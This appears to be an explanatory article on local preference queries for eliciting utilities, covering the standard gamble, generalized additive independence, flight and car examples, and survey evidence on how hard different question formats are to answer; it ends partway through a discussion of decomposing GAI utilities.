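# Local preference queries: asking whether a partial outcome beats a lottery

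## What does a local preference query ask?

A local preference query is a question that software asks to learn what a person wants before making a choice for them. The software names a few features of a possible outcome and asks whether the person would rather have them for certain or take a gamble between a better and a worse version of them, with everything else about the outcome staying the same. Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, introduced the method in 2005 in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* and developed it further in 2007 in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*. The method belongs to preference elicitation, a field between decision analysis and artificial intelligence that studies how to ask people about their preferences without tiring them.

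One local preference query about flights, abridged here, asks a traveller to choose between 6 hours in business class and a gamble with a 20% chance of 3 hours in first class and an 80% chance of 7 hours or more in coach. None of the three flights has a connection. The traveller only has to pick an option and doesn't have to give a number.

### Too many outcomes to rate

Software already makes this sort of choice. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test for personal software agents, each agent runs one errand for a simulated user, such as booking a flight or ordering a laptop. The agent gets the user's request, a dated log of past preferences and a results page with six options. It may ask about the user's preferences, but its instructions include a warning that every question interrupts the user.

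An agent could go through a list of six options, but most catalogues are longer. An attribute is one feature on which outcomes differ, such as the duration of a flight. An outcome, or full outcome, has a value for every attribute, while a partial outcome has values for only some of them. The number of full outcomes is the product of the numbers of values for each attribute, so it grows quickly as attributes are added. A flight example that Braziunas and Boutilier used in 2008 has four attributes with 3, 3, 5 and 5 values, which makes 225 different flights. Their car-rental problem, in the 2005 paper, has 26 attributes with between two and nine values each, which makes 61,917,364,224 possible cars, and a customer who rated one every second would need a little under two thousand years to rate them all.

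Boutilier's course slides, *2534 Lecture 3*, show a plain list of ratings. A silver Toyota Prius scores 0.82, a black Acura TL scores 1.0, and the same Acura in blue scores 0.96. Even a change of color needs a new row. Nobody could fill in such a table for a large problem, so the software has to work out most of the ratings from a few answers, and what the ratings mean matters a great deal for working them out.

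### Utility and the standard gamble

The ratings are utilities, numbers that measure how much a person wants each outcome. A lottery gives one outcome with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. Its expected utility is p times the utility of the first outcome plus (1 − p) times the utility of the second. The scale is chosen so that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

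Local preference queries use lotteries because a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with three holidays. If you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, the numbers 1, 0.9 and 0 fit your ranking, but so do 1, 0.1 and 0. In the first case Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff, and in the second it is barely better than Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed a way to tell these cases apart. Their method is to offer you a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and to find the chance of Cardiff at which you no longer care which you get. If you would accept the lottery only at a high chance of Cardiff, you must value Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff.

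This is the standard gamble: the question at which p a person is indifferent between a sure outcome and a lottery between the best outcome and the worst. The answer is itself the utility, and the derivation takes one line. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Indifference means that the sure outcome x and the lottery have the same expected utility, so

u(x) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

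Someone who is indifferent at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff therefore has a utility of 3/4 for Bangkok. The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints is a convention. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would get 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The gamble measures a position between two endpoints, and numbers from different people's scales cannot be compared. The lack of comparability matters little for software that serves one user at a time.

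The derivation assumes that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few conditions can be described this way. Two of the conditions are that the person can compare any two options and that the comparisons never form a cycle. Whether real people meet the conditions is an empirical question, and any failure to meet them is also a problem for the method.

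Health researchers have long used the standard gamble to measure the utility of health states. In the conventional form described in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, respondents compare a guaranteed period in some health state with a lottery between perfect health and immediate death. Each respondent names the lowest chance of perfect health at which the two options are equally good, and the researchers record that chance as the utility of the health state.

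### A small flight example

Three attributes are enough to see how this carries over to products. Suppose a traveller cares about duration (4 or 7 hours), class (business or coach) and connections (none or one). That makes eight flights, and these are the traveller's utilities, which the software does not know when it starts asking:

| Duration and class | No connection | One connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
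| 4 hours, business | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 hours, coach | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 7 hours, business | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 7 hours, coach | 0.3 | 0.0 |

A default outcome, or reference outcome, is the full outcome whose values (the default levels) everyone assumes unless the question says otherwise. Here it is 4 hours in coach with no connection. Any outcome can be the default. Braziunas and Boutilier remark that the worst outcome is a common choice, but that something the user already has in mind is also useful. Boutilier suggests the car the user currently drives.

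The table has a structure that the software can exploit. Three extra hours lower this traveller's utility by 0.5 in coach, from 0.8 to 0.3, but by only 0.3 in business, from 1.0 to 0.7. The effect of duration therefore depends on class, so adding separate scores for duration and class could not reproduce the numbers. Class and connections also interact, since a connection lowers utility by 0.3 in coach and 0.2 in business. Duration and connections don't interact for a given class, because a connection lowers utility by the same amount on a short flight as on a long one.

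A factor is a small group of attributes whose values matter jointly. This traveller has two factors, {duration, class} and {class, connections}, which share the attribute class. Generalized additive independence (GAI) is the assumption that utility is a sum of terms, one for each factor. It allows factors to share attributes, unlike the older and more common additive model, which has a separate term for each attribute. GAI reduces the number of unknown quantities only trivially in a problem with eight flights, but in the car-rental problem, 13 factors of at most five attributes each reduce it from about 61.9 billion to 378.

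Some preference questions are simpler than a gamble. The trip-planning agents in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) are instructed to ask about only one attribute at a time. An agent may ask which direction the user prefers or how important the attribute is, but not about trade-offs between attributes. Such questions are easy for the user to answer. They would correctly show that the traveller in the table prefers shorter journeys, business class and fewer connections.

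But suppose only two flights still have seats, one of 7 hours in business with no connection and one of 4 hours in coach with a connection. The first is better on class and connections and the second on duration, so knowing the three directions is not enough to choose between them. Knowing that the traveller considers duration "very important" is not enough either, because saving three hours may or may not outweigh a better seat and a direct flight together. The first flight has a utility of 0.7 and the second 0.5, so a software agent that chose by duration alone would have booked the wrong flight.

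### Four kinds of question

Questions that do bear on trade-offs differ in two respects. A global query is about full outcomes, and a local query is about partial outcomes that belong to one factor. Either kind can come with a lottery or without one. With a lottery it is a bound query, because the answer puts a bound on a number, and without one it is a comparison query. For the traveller above, the four combinations might read like this:

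| | No lottery (comparison) | Lottery (bound) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local | With no connections, would you rather have 4 hours in coach or 7 hours in business? | With no connections, would you rather have 7 hours in business for sure, or a 50% chance of 4 hours in business and a 50% chance of 7 hours in coach? |
| Global | Would you rather have 4 hours in coach with one connection, or 7 hours in business with none? | Would you rather have 4 hours in coach with one connection for sure, or a 60% chance of 4 hours in business with no connection and a 40% chance of 7 hours in coach with one? |

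The traveller's answers follow from the table of utilities. In the local comparison, the traveller picks 4 hours in coach (0.8 against 0.7). In the local bound query, the lottery is worth 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, so the traveller keeps the sure 7 hours in business, worth 0.7. In the global comparison, the traveller picks the business flight (0.7 against 0.5). In the global bound query, the lottery is worth 0.6, so the traveller picks it over the sure flight, worth 0.5.

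The whole method depends on the local bound query, and the query about 6 hours in business class is an example. Its lottery is between the anchors of the factor, which are the best and worst combinations of duration and class when connections stay at their default level, rather than between the best and worst flights overall. The answer puts a bound on the partial outcome's local value, which is its position between the two anchors on a scale from 0 to 1. A traveller who prefers the 6 hours in business to the 20% gamble has told the software that this combination lies at least a fifth of the way up from 7 hours or more in coach to 3 hours in first class. A few global questions are still needed to determine how much the difference between the anchors matters relative to the rest of the flight. In the 2007 paper, these questions concern only full outcomes in which one factor is at its best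 or worst and all other attributes are at their default levels.

With only three attributes, a local question looks hardly shorter than a global one, because it still has to include connections. If we added a fourth attribute, such as the airline, that interacted with none of the others, both local questions in the table could stay unchanged, while both global questions would need an airline for every flight. The local questions can leave out the airline because it shares no factor with duration or class, but they must include connections, which share a factor with class.

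### Choosing a side or naming the probability

Both bound queries in the table fix the probability and ask for a choice, whereas the standard gamble asks the person to supply the probability. Braziunas and Boutilier (2005) give both versions of the local question. They first assume that a person can state the probability p at which they would be indifferent between a partial outcome and the lottery, which keeps the theory simple, and then move to the yes-or-no version as more realistic. In his slides, Boutilier describes a bound query as "easier to answer, much less info".

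A yes-or-no question about a lottery is easier to answer than a request for an exact probability. To value the 7-hour business flight with no connection directly, the traveller would have to know that it is exactly as good as a lottery with a 70% chance of the best of the eight flights and a 30% chance of the worst, and that the chance of the best is not 60% or 80%. With yes-or-no questions, the traveller takes the sure flight when the chance of the best flight is 50% and the lottery when it is 75%. These two answers place the flight's utility between 0.5 and 0.75, and further questions would narrow the range.

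Interviewers often reach the exact figure through a series of these comparisons anyway. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, a study of breast reconstruction, the interviewer started with a 100% chance of the patient's best outcome and lowered it until the patient chose the sure intermediate outcome. For example, a patient might choose between a certain good result and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent result and a 5% chance of a poor one, then between the same good result and a gamble at 90% and 10%, and so on. The interviewer had to repeat this procedure for seven intermediate outcomes.

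Software that only has to pick a flight can usually stop asking questions long before it knows a flight's exact utility. If the only other flight left has a utility of 0.5, and the traveller prefers the 7-hour business flight to a lottery with a 60% chance of the best flight, then the business flight's utility is above 0.6. The software can book it without finding out whether the exact figure is 0.65 or 0.7.

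## Why should it be easier to answer than a comparison of full outcomes?

Braziunas and Boutilier, who invented these queries, argue that people can't keep many attributes in mind at once. In 2005 they wrote, without citing a source, that comparing full outcomes can be "cognitively unmanageable" when there are more than a handful of attributes. Two years later they wrote that people "can meaningfully compare outcomes with no more than five or six attributes", citing a 1978 article by the marketing researchers Paul Green and V. Srinivasan. They concluded that global questions need local counterparts.

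They also thought that local questions are generally easier than global ones, and that most users will find it easier to compare two outcomes than to deal with a lottery, which requires them to judge a number. They offered no data for either claim. In the 2007 paper they tested the method on simulated users and listed experiments with people as future work, though they later ran a user study of a recommender system called UTPREF.

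Together, the two rankings make a local comparison the easiest question and a global lottery the hardest. They don't settle whether a local bound query is easier than a plain choice between two full outcomes, because the local query has fewer attributes but adds a lottery. The answer must depend on how many attributes the full outcomes have and how much difficulty the lottery adds. Lotteries cause their own errors even when there are few attributes, so evidence about the number of attributes can support only part of the claim that the local query is easier.

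### Where "five or six" comes from

The 1978 article reviews conjoint analysis, a family of survey methods that market researchers have used since the early 1970s. Respondents evaluate a set of product descriptions, and researchers infer from these evaluations how much each attribute contributes. In the most common version, the full-profile method, every description covers all the attributes, and respondents rate or rank the full set of descriptions.

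In *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing* (1990), Green and Srinivasan updated their review and restated the limit, writing that the full-profile method works very well with only a few attributes, "say, six or fewer". For somewhat more attributes they suggested tables that cover two attributes at a time, and from about ten they preferred other methods. They attributed the limit to information overload, citing a single study from 1975. Respondents who face too much information resort to simplifying tactics, and the results may then distort their true preferences. The word "say" suggests that six is a rule of thumb from two experienced reviewers, and their update doesn't measure how many attributes people can handle when comparing profiles.

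The rule also concerns a different task. The average commercial study at the time had 16 product descriptions with eight attributes each. A respondent who loses track partway through 16 descriptions might still manage a single choice between two flights with eight attributes. There is also a statistical reason to limit the number of attributes. If each of eight attributes has three levels, the usual model has more unknowns than 16 answers can determine.

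The update also contains some evidence against small questions. The tables with two attributes at a time are nearly as local as a question can be, and they involve no lottery. But some respondents forgot where they were in the table or fell into patterns, such as going through all the variations in one attribute before considering the other. In an experiment with five kinds of products and services, including televisions and yogurts, full profiles gave more reliable results than the tables. That finding is uncertain, because three earlier studies had found no difference and Green and Srinivasan objected to how the experimenters measured reliability.

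In two studies, Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a computer interview in which people compare pairs of partial descriptions, predicted people's evaluations of other products slightly less well than full profiles did, and the interviews took longer. The partial comparisons may not be the cause, because the interview also includes other kinds of questions. But even if each local query is easy to answer, the whole interview can still take longer.

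### How much there is to read

A simple count, which treats every attribute value and every probability as one item, illustrates when a local query requires less reading. Suppose that full outcomes have n attributes, k of which belong to the factor in question. The query must also fix the conditioning set, which consists of the c attributes outside the factor that share some other factor with its members.

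A local bound query describes three partial outcomes, the sure one and the two anchors in the lottery, with k values each. It also lists the c fixed values once, because all three outcomes share them, and one probability, because the other follows from it. The total is 3k + c + 1 items. Comparing two full outcomes takes 2n items, and comparing a sure full outcome with a lottery between two others takes 3n + 1. A local comparison without a lottery takes only 2k + c.

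| Problem | Local comparison | Local bound query | Full comparison | Full-outcome lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight with 3 attributes (k = 2, c = 1) | 5 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Flight with 4 attributes (k = 2, c = 1) | 5 | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Car rental with 26 attributes (k = 5) | 10 + c | 16 + c | 52 | 79 |

In the small flight example, the local bound query is longer than a full comparison of two flights. If we add the airline as a fourth attribute, the two are equally long. Each further attribute that has no connection to duration or class adds two items to the full comparison and none to the local query, so the difference in length depends almost entirely on the number of attributes, n.

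The size of the conditioning set also matters. In the worst case, the set contains every attribute outside the factor, so c = n − k and the local bound query has 2k + n + 1 items. That is fewer than the 2n items in a full comparison whenever n > 2k + 1. With a factor of five attributes, the local bound query is therefore always shorter if the problem has 12 or more attributes. In the car-rental problem, it has at most 37 items.

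The worst case does happen in smaller problems. Braziunas and Boutilier illustrate conditioning sets with an example that has seven attributes in five overlapping factors. One factor contains only attributes 4 and 5, and its conditioning set is attributes 2 and 6, so a local bound query about it has 9 items, compared with 14 for a full comparison. But another factor contains attributes 1, 2, 3 and 6, and each of the other three attributes shares a factor with at least one of these. A local bound query about this factor therefore has to mention all seven attributes and has 16 items, more than the full comparison.

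The count also assumes that each full outcome is written out in full, which a sensible designer would avoid. If two cars differ on six attributes and agree on the other 20, the screen can show the six and add that everything else is the same. The full comparison then has about 12 items instead of 52. So a local query is shorter partly because it holds attributes equal, which a full comparison can also do. Braziunas and Boutilier come close to this point in a footnote, where they suggest that the effort of answering a question could depend on how many attributes it involves and how many of those are not at their default levels.

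Reading is only a stand-in for difficulty. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* points out that researchers usually can't observe how difficult a choice is, so they use measures of its complexity instead. In that survey, respondents rated the difficulty of each choice they made. Nobody appears to have collected such ratings for local bound queries and full comparisons side by side.

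### Why more attributes could lead to worse answers

*Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice* (Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest, 2001) describes a choice as a series of small mental steps, such as reading a value, comparing two values, adding, or eliminating an option. To compare two flights properly on every attribute, a traveller has to read each value, judge how much each difference matters, and keep a running total in working memory, which holds only a few things at a time. Each extra attribute adds steps and makes it easier to lose track of the total.

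A person who faces more steps can either work harder or skip some of them. Conlon and colleagues summarize simulations from 1985 in which accuracy fell as choices became more complex, when effort stayed the same. They also cite work from 1990 concluding that people may switch to simpler, less accurate rules as complexity grows.

One such rule is to compare two options on the most important attribute and look at the next only if they tie. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, illustrate it with houses. Someone who cares most about a garage will pick a house with one over a house without, whatever else the second house offers.

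Shortcuts only occasionally produce wrong answers, but those answers do disproportionate harm because the software assumes each answer reflects everything in the question. In the earlier choice between the 4-hour coach flight with a connection and the direct 7-hour business flight, a traveller who looks only at the duration will pick coach, even though business is better. The software then records that the coach flight has the higher utility and, unless it allows for mistakes, rules out the traveller's real utilities for the rest of the interview.

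A local query gives the traveller fewer attributes to skip, but they may still skip some of those that remain. Someone who cares mostly about duration may ignore class even when the question includes only those two attributes.

### What happens when some attributes are equal

Most of the experimental evidence comes from discrete choice experiments, surveys common in health economics in which people repeatedly choose between described options. The experiments discussed here contain no lotteries like those in a local bound query, so they provide evidence only about the attributes, and at best apply to local comparison queries.

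The closest experiment is by Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*. They asked 3,320 Dutch adults to each make 21 choices between two states of health. Each state had five attributes (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression), and each attribute had five levels. They randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the survey. In the basic version, they did nothing to make attributes match between the two states. In another, they made three of the five attributes equal in every pair, which they call overlap. The remaining versions used color, with or without overlap.

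In the basic version, 13.7% of people dropped out during the choices. With overlap 9.6% did, which is 30% fewer. Overlap also made choices 30% more consistent. Consistency here has a precise meaning. The researchers assume that people choose the option with the higher score, where

score = λ × (value of the attributes) + random error.

With a larger λ, choices depend more on the attributes and less on chance. In a standard model of this kind, if people pick the better of two options 73% of the time in the basic version, a 30% larger λ raises that to about 78% for the same pair. Overlap and color together increased consistency by more than 60%, which would raise the 73% to at least 83%.

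This is good evidence for part of the inventors' claim. The experiment was large and randomized, and a local query also holds attributes equal, through its conditioning set. Of the people who dropped out of the basic version, 55% had a low level of education, compared with 32% of those who finished it. An average over everyone who completes a survey therefore understates how hard the questions are for some of the people the software is supposed to serve.

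However, the equal attributes stayed on the screen, so the experiment shows the effect of making attributes equal, but not whether leaving them out would help further. Shading the levels from light to dark purple without any overlap also worked surprisingly well, with a dropout rate of 9.8%, practically the same as with overlap. A better layout might make full comparisons easier too, so a fair test should compare local queries with well-designed full comparisons.

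Jonker and colleagues also estimated how many of the five attributes people took into account. In *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, the average was only two without overlap or color, three with either, and four with both. These numbers come from a statistical model of the choices, not from watching people read, but they fit poorly with a threshold at five or six attributes, because without overlap or color people were already ignoring most of the description at five.

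That is a problem for local queries about large factors. The largest factors in the car-rental problem have five attributes, and all five can differ between the sure option and the two anchors. Such a query has as many differing attributes as the version of the health survey that people found hardest, plus a third description and a probability. If the health results carry over, a person may answer it by looking at two or three of the attributes. The results may not carry over fully, because choosing a rental car is more familiar than comparing states of illness. Still, the claim that local queries are easier seems much stronger for a factor of two attributes, such as duration and class, than for a factor of five.

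### Is the problem length or conflict?

Conlon and colleagues obtained a result that goes against the simple version of the claim. They varied the size of the choice, with three, four, five or seven products and either three or seven attributes, and found no significant effect of size on accuracy. Their main measure of accuracy compares a person's choices with random picking and with perfect choosing:

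accuracy = (average utility of the person's choices − average utility of random picks) ÷ (utility of the best option − average utility of random picks).

The two flights have utilities of 0.7 and 0.5, so picking at random gives an average of 0.6. Someone who picks the better flight nine times out of ten averages 0.68. That is 0.08 of the possible 0.1 gain over random picking, so the accuracy is 0.8. The researchers estimated people's utilities from the choices because they couldn't observe the utilities directly.

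Accuracy did depend on how hard the trade-offs were. Choices are harder when the options are close in overall utility, and when one option is much better on some attributes and much worse on others. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into larger choices but don't adjust enough for difficult trade-offs, which are less visible at first glance. If that is right, a longer question takes more effort but doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. However, the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that there is none, and seven attributes is far fewer than 26.

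The two experiments can be reconciled. Jonker and colleagues kept all five attributes on the screen and changed how many of them differed. An attribute with the same level in both options requires no trade-off, so overlap removed trade-offs more than it removed text. Trade-offs were also what mattered in the experiment by Conlon and colleagues. On this reading, a local query helps mainly because it fixes the attributes outside the factor, which limits how many things the person must weigh against each other. The reading-load count is only a rough measure of this.

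A study described by Pommeranz and colleagues points in the same direction. It looked at two ways to tell decision software which attributes matter. People either rated the importance of each attribute separately or compared two attributes and said which was more important. Both questions are short, but the comparison forced a trade-off, and people found it more effortful, felt more inner conflict and were less willing to accept the software. Local queries also force trade-offs, between attributes that interact.

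A local bound query can also become hard without becoming any longer. Braziunas and Boutilier point out that asking at the midpoint of the remaining range is efficient because the answer halves that range. Suppose the software does this for the 7-hour flight in business class, with connections fixed at none. The first lottery, at 50%, is worth 0.65, as before, against 0.7 for the sure flight. If the traveller answers correctly, the next lotteries are at 75%, 62.5% and 56.25%, and the last is worth about 0.694. The fourth question has eight items, like the first, but the traveller now has to detect a difference of less than 0.01. Questions about full outcomes have the same problem when the software uses the midpoint.

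### Asking people how much effort it took

Pommeranz and colleagues measured effort more directly. They had 32 students and researchers, mostly in information technology, express their preferences about holidays in eight ways. Each holiday combined a location, a type of accommodation and an activity, with three options for each, making 27 possible holidays. After each task, the participants rated how much effort it took and how much they liked it.

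Sorting all 27 holidays took the most effort and was the least popular task. Sorting the three values of one attribute at a time took little effort (rated 2.0 out of 7 on average), and people liked it fairly well. The researchers conclude that people appreciate dealing with only a small part of a complex choice.

This supports the general idea behind local questions, but the number of things to sort changed along with the number of attributes, and sorting 27 cards is tedious whatever is on them. When participants rated nine whole holidays one at a time on an ordinary scale, the average effort was 2.75, not far above the easy task. The whole holidays also had only three attributes, few enough for anyone to handle.

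The study illustrates why questions about single attributes aren't enough. In one task, participants changed a holiday one attribute at a time until they found their favorite and their least favorite. For 34% of them, the two holidays had at least one value in common. Someone who always liked camping less than hotels and apartments would have no reason to choose it for both. But a person may well want to camp on an active holiday in Scandinavia and hate the idea of camping on a city trip. Local queries allow for this because they ask about the attributes of a factor jointly, but this loses some of the simplicity that the participants liked.

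Interviews suggest how people handle attributes that don't differ. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* reports interviews with Australian adults about the choices they were making. The survey used colors to show severity, which participants said helped them find matching attributes. Some skipped any attributes with the same color. Others counted colors instead of weighing the descriptions, and some overlooked a difference in how many years a health state would last. Skipping equal attributes saves effort and does no harm in this kind of comparison. In a local query, however, the fixed values also define the situation the person should imagine, so someone who skips them may imagine a different one.

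### Surveys that show a few attributes at a time

Researchers still tend to follow the old limit on the number of attributes. *Stated Choice Methods in Long-Acting and Extended-Release HIV Technologies*, a review of 50 studies, found a median of five attributes and a range of four to seven. *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment*, a review of choice experiments, found a usual range of four to seven and a maximum of ten. This practice isn't evidence that the limit is correct, and it means researchers seldom see how people handle descriptions with 20 or 30 attributes, where local queries would save the most reading.

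When a study needs more attributes, researchers often show only some of them in each question. *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* uses a design much like a local comparison query to study eight attributes of a treatment. Each question offers three treatments that differ on up to five attributes. The other three attributes appear above the question at levels shared by all three treatments, such as a 0% risk or no change in weight. The respondent reads 15 values and three fixed ones, instead of the 24 values in three full descriptions. The researchers rotate attributes in and out of the questions to spread them evenly, whereas a local query keeps interacting attributes together.

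*Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments*, a survey protocol, goes further and shows only four of 14 attributes in each choice between two treatments, which reduces the reading from 28 values to eight. *The Fold-in, Fold-out Design for DCE Choice Tasks* keeps all 15 attributes of a lung disease in the question but "folds" some groups of them, so that a person is, for instance, moderately limited in all activities at once. The respondent can take in a folded group as one item. This shortens the question while still covering the whole outcome, but the attributes in a folded group can no longer be varied separately.

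All three teams designed their questions to be less burdensome. To show that the designs succeed, researchers would have to give some respondents all the attributes and compare the two groups, as Jonker and colleagues did for overlap. Testing local bound queries would take at least four groups, one for each combination of partial or full outcomes with or without a lottery. Otherwise, the ease of considering fewer attributes could hide any difficulty added by the lottery.

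Shorter questions also carry a risk. *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates* (2010) mentions researchers who warn that an overly simple design may omit something that matters to the decision. A person asked only about a flight's duration and class may wonder about the airline or silently assume one. Even if they do neither, their answer covers only part of a flight, and the software can use it only if no choice of airline could have reversed it.

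## How can a question that leaves out most attributes have a definite answer?

A question about duration and class has the same answer whatever the airline, provided the airline raises or lowers the value of every option in the question by the same amount. Whether it does so depends on the structure of the traveller's utility. It does in the simplest case, where no attribute affects the value of any other.

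### When every attribute counts separately

Additive utility is a sum with one term for each attribute:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

In Boutilier's car example, color has a weight of 0.2, the number of doors 0.3 and engine power 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, red scores 1.0, blue 0.7 and grey 0. A red car with two doors (score 1.0) and 280 horsepower (score 0.7) has a utility of 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

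Suppose the software asks this buyer to choose between a blue car for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of red and a 40% chance of grey. Blue contributes 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 to the utility, and the lottery contributes 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 on average. The doors and the engine add the same amount to both options. The buyer therefore prefers blue whatever the doors and engine are, so the question doesn't have to mention them.

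Most procedures for rating people and products rely on additivity, often implicitly, as the decision theorist Peter Fishburn pointed out in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965). Fishburn defined additivity using hypothetical gambles. A lottery's marginals on an attribute are the probabilities of that attribute's values, ignoring the other attributes. In the usual form of the definition, attributes are additively independent if a person is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same marginals on every attribute, which means the person doesn't care which values occur together.

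Bacchus and Grove, in *Graphical models for preference and utility* (1995), give an example in which people do care how attributes are combined. Someone assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy, and 0 to being neither. One lottery gives each of the four combinations a 25% chance. Another gives a 50% chance of both and a 50% chance of neither. Each lottery offers a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, but the first has an expected utility of 2 and the second has 2.5. No sum of a health term and a wealth term can reproduce these preferences, because health adds 4 for a wealthy person and only 2 for a poor one.

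Even so, this person prefers a higher chance of health at either level of wealth. Bacchus and Grove call this utility independence, meaning that preferences among lotteries over some attributes stay the same whatever values we fix for the others. It is weaker than additive independence but still enough to give a local question a definite answer. However, it may not hold for the attributes the software would ask about, and Bacchus and Grove note that it often doesn't break the utility function into pieces as useful as those additive independence gives.

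### Independence between factors

The traveller from the flight example fails the test for additive independence. On direct flights, an even chance of 4 hours in business or 7 hours in coach has an expected utility of 0.65, while an even chance of 4 hours in coach or 7 hours in business has an expected utility of 0.75. Additive independence requires these to be equal, because both lotteries have the same marginals on duration and class. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, suggest checking additive independence with pairs of 50–50 lotteries like these, using three or four levels of each attribute.

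Generalized additive independence asks for less. It requires indifference only between lotteries that have the same marginals on every factor, where a marginal on a factor gives the probability of each combination of the factor's values. The two lotteries above don't have to be equally good, because 4 hours in business has a 50% chance in one and no chance in the other. The following two do:

- a 50% chance of 4 hours in business with no connection, and a 50% chance of 7 hours in business with one connection;
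- a 50% chance of 4 hours in business with one connection, and a 50% chance of 7 hours in business with no connection.

The two lotteries give the same probability to each combination of duration and class, and to each combination of class and connections. They differ only in whether the connection comes with the long flight or the short one. Their expected utilities, (1.0 + 0.5) ÷ 2 and (0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 2, both equal 0.75.

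In 1967 Fishburn proved that this condition holds exactly when utility is a sum of terms, one for each factor:

u(x) = u₁(factor 1) + u₂(factor 2) + … + uₘ(factor m).

One direction of the proof assumes that utility is such a sum. A lottery's expected utility is then the sum of the terms' expected values, and each of these depends only on the marginal on its own factor. So two lotteries with the same marginals on every factor have the same expected utility. Correlations between the factors don't affect it, as Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman note in *UCP-Networks* (2001).

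For the other direction, we start from the indifference and have to find the terms. With the traveller's two factors, this takes a single pair of lotteries. Take any flight, and use the default levels of 4 hours and no connection. Compare an even chance of

- (duration, class, connections) or (4 hours, class, none)

with an even chance of

- (duration, class, none) or (4 hours, class, connections).

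The class is the same in all four flights, and the two lotteries have the same marginals on both factors. The traveller must therefore be indifferent between them, so the utilities in each pair have the same sum. Rearranging gives

u(duration, class, connections) = u(duration, class, none) + u(4 hours, class, connections) − u(4 hours, class, none).

The first part on the right depends only on duration and class, and the other two depend only on class and connections, so the formula is a sum with one term per factor. We subtract the last part because the first two both include the value of the class. For 7 hours in business with one connection, the formula gives 0.7 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.5, as in the table of utilities. For 7 hours in coach with one connection, it gives 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0. Two of the eight utilities therefore follow from the other six.

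Fishburn's general formula works in the same way for any number of factors. With three factors F, G and H, write u(F) for the utility of the outcome that keeps x's values for the attributes in F and has default levels everywhere else. Write u(FG) for the utility of the outcome that keeps only the values of the attributes that F and G share, and so on. Then

u(x) = [u(F) + u(G) + u(H)] − [u(FG) + u(FH) + u(GH)] + u(FGH).

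We add the utilities for single factors, subtract those for the overlaps of two factors, and add back the one for the overlap of all three. Boutilier works through an example with five attributes, A to E, and the factors ABC, BCD and DE. Since ABC and DE share no attributes, two of the seven utilities cancel. The utility of any outcome then depends on the utilities of five others: three in which only one factor keeps its values, one in which only B and C do, and one in which only D does.

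Braziunas and Boutilier call these simpler outcomes key outcomes. The software could calculate every other utility from the utilities of all the key outcomes. But a key outcome is still a full outcome, so a direct question about it is a global question.

### Why the terms mean nothing on their own

Asking about one term of the sum at a time works with additive utility, because each term is unique up to a constant, but it doesn't work when factors overlap.

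Braziunas and Boutilier show why with three attributes and the factors {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Suppose the first value of attribute 1 scores 10 in the first term when attribute 2 has its first value, and 5 when attribute 2 has its second value. The person seems to prefer the first value of attribute 2. But we can subtract 5 from the first term wherever attribute 2 has its first value, add 5 wherever it has its second, and make the opposite changes in the second term. This swaps the 10 and the 5, but the total utility of every outcome does not change. We could add any function of attribute 2 to one term and subtract it from the other in the same way, so the same preferences have infinitely many decompositions.

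The same is true of the flight example. In the table below, version A contains the terms from Fishburn's formula, and version B moves 0.5 from one coach term to the other.

| Term | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours, business | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 hours, coach | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 7 hours, business | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 7 hours, coach | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Business, no connection | 0 | 0 |
| Business, one connection | −0.2 | −0.2 |
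| Coach, no connection | 0 | −0.5 |
| Coach, one connection | −0.3 | −0.8 |

Both versions give the same utilities for all eight flights. But someone looking only at the terms for duration and class in version B would wrongly conclude that the traveller prefers coach to business on both short and long flights. If the software asked for the value of "4 hours in coach" as a separate term, there would be no correct answer, because 0.8 and 1.3 fit the traveller's preferences equally well.

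Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, give the general rule. Two decompositions of the same utility can differ by constants and by functions of the attributes that factors share, provided all the changes add up to zero. They use it to object to a claim in Braziunas's 2012 work that the terms have a well-defined meaning. Even Fishburn's own terms can mislead, as their example shows:

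u = x₂ + x₁x₃ + max(x₁, x₂).

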